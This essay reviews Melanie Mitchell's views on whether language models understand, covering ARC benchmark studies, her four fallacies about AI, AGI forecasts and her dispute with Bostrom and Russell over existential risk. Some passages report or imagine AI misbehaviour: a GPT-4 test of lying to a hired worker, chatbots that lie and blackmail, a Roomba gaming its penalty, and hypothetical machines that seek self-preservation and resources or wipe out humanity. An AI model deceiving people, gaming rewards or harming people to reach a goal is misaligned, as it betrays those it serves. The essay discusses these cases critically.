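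In one puzzle the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. It fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. In another, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude chose the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, and happened to get the right grid. The numbers matter because ARC testers usually give models each grid as text, with an arbitrary code from 0 to 9 for each colour. Beger and colleagues tried pictures as well. These are the results at a medium setting, with the models free to run code:

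| | Correct grids from text | Correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule stated, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% | 73.0% | – |

(The second column of figures is for text in the case of the models and for images in the case of people.)

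The scores overstate the models' grasp of the concepts when the tasks are presented as text and understate it when they are presented as images. On the image tasks, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. They had trouble reading the images, for example in working out a grid's size.

A model's stated rule may not be how it solved the puzzle, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the rule. The human figure is less certain, because about 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were off target, people's share of off-target rules would rise from 7% to 26%, level with o3. That is unlikely, because people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and values much less often. No one has tested people on arrays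 of numbers, and they might take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues answer that they are disputing the inference from a high score on number-coded puzzles to humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that inference, whatever people would do.

### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more than apply it once. *PotARCin*, from September 2026, tests this on five dimensions. After seeing the examples in an ARC puzzle, a model must write a program that applies the rule (definition), judge whether each of five grid pairs follows it (classification), create a new pair that follows it (constrained generation), correct a faulty pair (editing), and work back from an output to a possible input (inversion).

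GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the usual way. The other two models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, solved 63% and 73%. When the models had to pass all five dimensions, they scored between 21% and 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, they scored between 1% and 8%.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also contradicted themselves, which is more telling. Beger, Yi and Mitchell examined cases where a model had written a correct program but answered another question about the same rule wrongly. On the public puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. The models had therefore stated the right rule and then failed to use it, rather than consistently following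 a mistaken one.

The scores lack a human comparison because the team did not measure how people do on all five dimensions. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort to save money, so more thinking time might narrow the gap.

In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues found similar inconsistency in models whose weights anyone can download. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts and gave each puzzle ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

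Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models, where the evidence is more favourable to them. If a model has abstracted an operation such as recolouring or moving an object, its internal states for puzzles that share the operation should resemble each other, even when the puzzles look different. In one middle layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the states for two puzzles with the same operation were more alike than those for two puzzles with different operations in 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure hardly changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. ConceptARC's own concepts, such as inside and outside, showed up less clearly, at 64.5%. So the model does have abstractions of a sort, though they match the operations more closely than the benchmark's intended concepts. The researchers have not established that the model uses these abstractions to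 solve the puzzles.

### What would count as understanding?

Mitchell has not named a result that would settle whether language models understand. She suspects that any test may contain hidden correlations, which makes her position hard to refute, because applied strictly, that suspicion would rule out every test of behaviour. Her more recent work is easier to challenge, because a model that passed all five dimensions of PotARCin on new puzzles would have the many-sided understanding she described to Strogatz, at least for coloured grids. She also told Quanta Magazine that she hopes researchers will learn to interpret a model's internal workings well enough to explain what it can and cannot do.

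People make mistakes too. They miss about a quarter of the grids in ConceptARC, which its designers meant to be easy, but nobody concludes that they lack the concept of inside and outside. Mitchell is concerned with the pattern of failure. In *Jagged Intelligence*, her summer 2026 essay for The Yale Review, she wrote that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but that this does not hold for AI. Her example is a sum about a boy who picks kiwis on three days, five of them "a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, but researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details of this kind made several models do dramatically worse.

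She also wrote that such unhumanlike failures have persisted as the systems have progressed. PotARCin supports this for models from early 2026, with the reservation about low effort. Developers have since released stronger models, and these experiments cannot show how much of the inconsistency remains in them.

Strogatz also reminded her of her remark that machines like the Breakout program could not transfer their brilliance to anything else. She replied that the program had learned a single game, whereas LLMs have been trained on so much that "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". Researchers would like to know whether a task resembles a model's training data, but outsiders seldom know what the data contained. She no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a field like mathematics, where models have recently solved open problems. She granted that models are good at combining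 ideas from different areas, and called that creative, but she did not accept that they have been trained on everything to do with being human.

The question still has a clear meaning for tasks created after a model was trained. PotARCin's 50 handmade puzzles were such tasks, and every model did much worse on them than on the originals. But its designers estimate that the new puzzles are harder, so the drop cannot be attributed to poor transfer alone.

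## The four fallacies and the doubts about AGI and existential risk

In April 2021, a month after the TWIML episode, Mitchell published *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), which tries to explain why AI researchers so often expect human-level machines too soon. Their field has swung between "springs" of optimism and investment and "winters" when funding dries up. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, during a winter, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. She blames the cycle partly on four fallacies about intelligence.

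### Narrow and general intelligence

The first fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so any impressive program is a step towards AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. Mitchell sees common sense as the main obstacle to AGI. She means people's vast everyday knowledge of objects and each other, and the ability to use it to predict what will happen and decide what to do.

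One of her examples was GPT-3, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". It now looks like a poor example, because GPT-3's successors can do far more kinds of work. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6*, a podcast from late 2024, Mitchell agreed that ChatGPT was in some sense more general than anything before it, though not reliable enough for her to call it AGI. Her other examples are better, since nothing comparable came from the chess computer Deep Blue or IBM's quiz-playing Watson. The fallacy is a good warning about any single success, but it gives no way to tell in advance which successes will lead to more general AI.

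### Easy things and hard things

The second fallacy is that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", meaning that whatever is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had spent a billion years on perception and movement, which people do so well that they don't notice how complex they are, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. When DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging. Charades is easy for people, but it requires acting, language and a theory of mind, and no machine in 2021 could play it.

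She listed three things people do effortlessly as the hardest challenges for machines: making sense of what they see, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. Within two years, ChatGPT could carry on a fluent conversation. This counts against Mitchell's list more than against Moravec, who wrote about perception and mobility. Vision still fits his paradox to some extent, since the models that Beger and colleagues tested in 2025 did far worse on ConceptARC puzzles when they were shown as pictures than as text. But the supply of data may explain the pattern better than evolution does, because people have written down an enormous amount of conversation and very little about how to move through a crowd.

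Mitchell had already listed mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines, and the results of 2026 support this. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

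In July, Strogatz asked Mitchell about an earlier AI success, on a geometry problem left by Paul Erdős. She told Quanta Magazine that it reminded her of an old program by Douglas Lenat, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones. She wondered how many wrong paths the new model had taken. OpenAI's October model failed often. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made headway on about one in eleven. But people no longer have to do all the sorting. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

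Mitchell asked more broadly whether success in mathematics means that machines are on their way to "taking over everything", or whether it resembles Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little in other fields. Language models can do much more than mathematics, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. But mathematics suits language models unusually well, because a proof is either right or wrong and developers can check it. Mitchell pointed out that even physics has many open-ended questions with no equivalent of a proof.

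### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" in 1976 for a label that implies a program has an ability nobody has shown it to have. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND is assuming what he needs to prove. McDermott said the programmer should call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in 2021. An IBM executive had said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Researchers also gave tests names such as "Reading Comprehension", so when a machine beat the human score, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading.

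Newer labels include "reasoning model" and "chain of thought", the name for the steps such a model writes out. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (2025), a public conversation at Princeton, Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan discussed whether anyone can avoid such words. Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society, had tried to keep them out of a book he co-wrote and given up. Mitchell also thought the alternatives awkward, and asked only that people not take their own words too literally.

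In an interview with The Hub (2023), Mitchell discussed a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She had looked into the test and found that a person suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in. GPT-4 could not access the web. Saying that it had "hired" a worker made it sound far more independent than it was.

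McDermott's rule requires whoever uses a label to justify it. People can now justify saying that some language models prove theorems, because it plainly describes what those models do. "Understands" is harder to justify while models contradict their own rules, as they did in PotARCin.

### Intelligence and the body

The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Many AI researchers have pictured the mind as a computer, with the body supplying input and carrying out orders. Mitchell saw this assumption in a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that hardware engineers would close the gap between networks with billions of connections and brains with trillions. She counters it with research on embodied cognition. The brain's systems for thinking have many connections to those for sensing and moving, and people describe abstract things in physical terms, as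 when they "grasp" an idea.

LLMs are a severe test of this view because they have no bodies. Mitchell told Strogatz in 2026 that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI so far. Her claim has become more cautious. In the 2024 podcast she thought there was a limit to what a disembodied system could do, but she allowed that almost unlimited data and computing power might bring machines close to what people learn by living in the world. She called this a "crazy, inefficient, and non-sustainable way to get to intelligence". The next year she told Narayanan that her belief in embodiment was an intuition without a proof. She said different routes might lead to the same abilities, but she expected the embodied one to be far more efficient.

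She pointed to evidence from psychology that people learn quickly and effectively through their bodies. She had mentioned earlier that ChatGPT reportedly trained on 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered. That comparison omits everything the child has seen and touched, which may be why the child needs fewer words. Narayanan agreed that learners should act on the world rather than passively take in data, but he suggested that a purely digital system could do this too. Research on embodied cognition cannot settle that, because it is about how people think, and an LLM may not need a body even if people do.

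### Tasks, jobs and forecasts

By 2026 Mitchell was also warning that it is "almost like a fallacy" to believe that a system can do a job because it can do the tasks in that job. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them within about five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI beats doctors on some tests of reading scans. Narayanan attributes this to researchers measuring a small part of a job, watching the score rise, and overlooking the hundred other parts that require context. Chatbots have passed the bar exam, for example, but courts have punished lawyers for submitting briefs with citations that chatbots made up.

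The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work than an exam is. It gives AI agents paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly three projects in five, a failure rate few clients would accept from a freelancer, and a freelance project is more clearly defined than a radiologist's job. But the index measures complete pieces of work, and the sixteenfold rise suggests that Mitchell's distinction may protect some jobs less than it has protected radiology.

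The same distinction affects what people mean by AGI. Mitchell noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind's definition covers only cognitive tasks, which treats them as separable from physical ones. She also noted that OpenAI's covers economically valuable tasks, which leaves it unclear whether raising a child counts. She suspects that companies will keep changing the definition until AGI gets "defined into existence".

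Her own forecast was once very long. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, an essay for The New York Times, wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". Current forecasts are mostly shorter, though they concern different milestones:

- The AI Futures Project, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.
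- The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, said 2047.

The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's mathematics results and Fable 5.2's score. On the other side, the AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). A month later, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind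 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Mitchell is right that confident predictions have often failed, which is a reason to distrust precise dates, including distant ones. Even the slower of these two forecasts puts the milestone only about three decades after her 2019 essay.

### The argument with Bostrom and Russell

Whether such machines would be dangerous is a separate matter. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), Mitchell sets out the case made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Stuart Russell. It has four main premises:

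- An intelligent entity is one that chooses actions it can expect to achieve its objectives.
- How intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.
- Whatever its final goal, an intelligent agent will try to survive, improve itself and acquire resources, as long as these help it reach the goal.
- Researchers will soon build a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain.

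In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips turns all the world's resources into paper clips. Russell imagines a climate-control system that has to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero.

Mitchell objects first that these stories are incoherent. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom and social skills", yet the climate machine lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted this solution. She also objects to the orthogonality thesis itself, because she thinks the parts of intelligence are entangled. She knows of nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that "pure" rationality could exist apart from emotions, desires, a sense of self and a social upbringing. She therefore thinks nobody could simply insert a goal into a generally intelligent machine,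 and expects it to develop its goals as people do, by growing up in a culture and absorbing values along the way.

Proponents of the argument answer Mitchell's first objection by saying that a machine could understand human wishes perfectly and not be moved by them. In the discussion of von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt writes that "Intelligence tells you what to do, not what to want." A machine with common sense may know that people don't want to die but have no reason to care.

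Mitchell has heard this reply many times. In 2024 she said, "I don't think that's how intelligence works or could work," though she acknowledged that both sides were speculating. She also doubted that anyone would give a machine all the world's resources and tell it to fix the climate by any means.

Her second objection depends on evidence from human beings. Von Wendt thinks a dangerous machine would need a model of the world that includes itself, but no emotions or humanlike experience. Mitchell had addressed this kind of point in her March 2021 workshop talk, where she treated "pure" intelligence as a fifth fallacy. According to Millhouse and colleagues, she argued that it was too hasty to dismiss curiosity or cooperation as human quirks, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. This gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's thesis but doesn't refute it, because Bostrom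 claims only that the combinations are possible. For the same reason, as one commenter on von Wendt's post observed, the thesis is little help in judging how likely a catastrophe is.

A human upbringing would not guarantee good values either. Harris pointed out that Hitler had parents too, and asked whether a badly raised superintelligence could threaten humanity. Mitchell agreed that it was possible but thought the risk very distant.

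LLMs partly support each side. They have absorbed a great deal of common sense from human writing and would easily recognise that killing everyone is a bad climate policy. On this point, Mitchell's expectation was more accurate than the climate story. But LLMs are already fairly general without having grown up with goals of their own. Developers shape their behaviour through further training, and users give them tasks. This is closer to Bostrom's picture than to Mitchell's.

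Mitchell took another version of Russell's worry more seriously. Harris suggested that the real danger was solutions that cause subtle harm, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Mitchell called this a good counter-argument and gave the example of Bitcoin, whose inventors may not have foreseen its effect on the environment. Her 2022 essay describes a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards after a programmer penalised it for hitting things with its front bumper. She thinks such accidents don't require superintelligence, and told Harris that giving autonomy to unintelligent machines was much more of a threat.

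### Her view of risk since 2019

In 2019 Mitchell wrote that speculation about superintelligence belonged to science fiction and could not be a basis for policy. In April 2021 she told Harris that existential risk was not impossible, but that nearer dangers deserved the attention. She listed fake text, images and video first, then bias, excessive trust in unreliable systems, autonomous weapons and surveillance. She also agreed that malicious people might eventually use AI to do something disastrous. When asked whether society would adapt in time, she said no and cited the spread of disinformation on social media.

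She was more hopeful in June 2023, when she joined Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to argue against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. At the Toronto event, described in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), they debated the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Beforehand she told The Hub that AI systems "don't want anything" and that a malicious user was the only plausible route to catastrophe. She did not believe that would happen either, because society's layers of institutions and technology protect it from sudden shocks. She was also optimistic about regulation. The audience's support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, but the voting system had failed and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the change means little.

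In 2024 Mitchell put these harms first: deepfakes, cloned voices used in scams, fake nude pictures of women, and "slop", the AI-generated material filling the internet. She told Narayanan in 2025 that better systems can create a new danger, because people stop watching a self-driving car once it rarely makes mistakes. That July, she wrote about chatbots that lie and blackmail.

Her 2019 essay also listed, among the speculations of Bostrom and Russell's camp, a machine that makes discoveries to increase its own cognitive power. By July 2026, her son, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning, was worried that AI would soon do all the research and improve itself. Mitchell told Strogatz that she would be worried too if she were starting out today, but that she did not know whether she would share her son's prediction.
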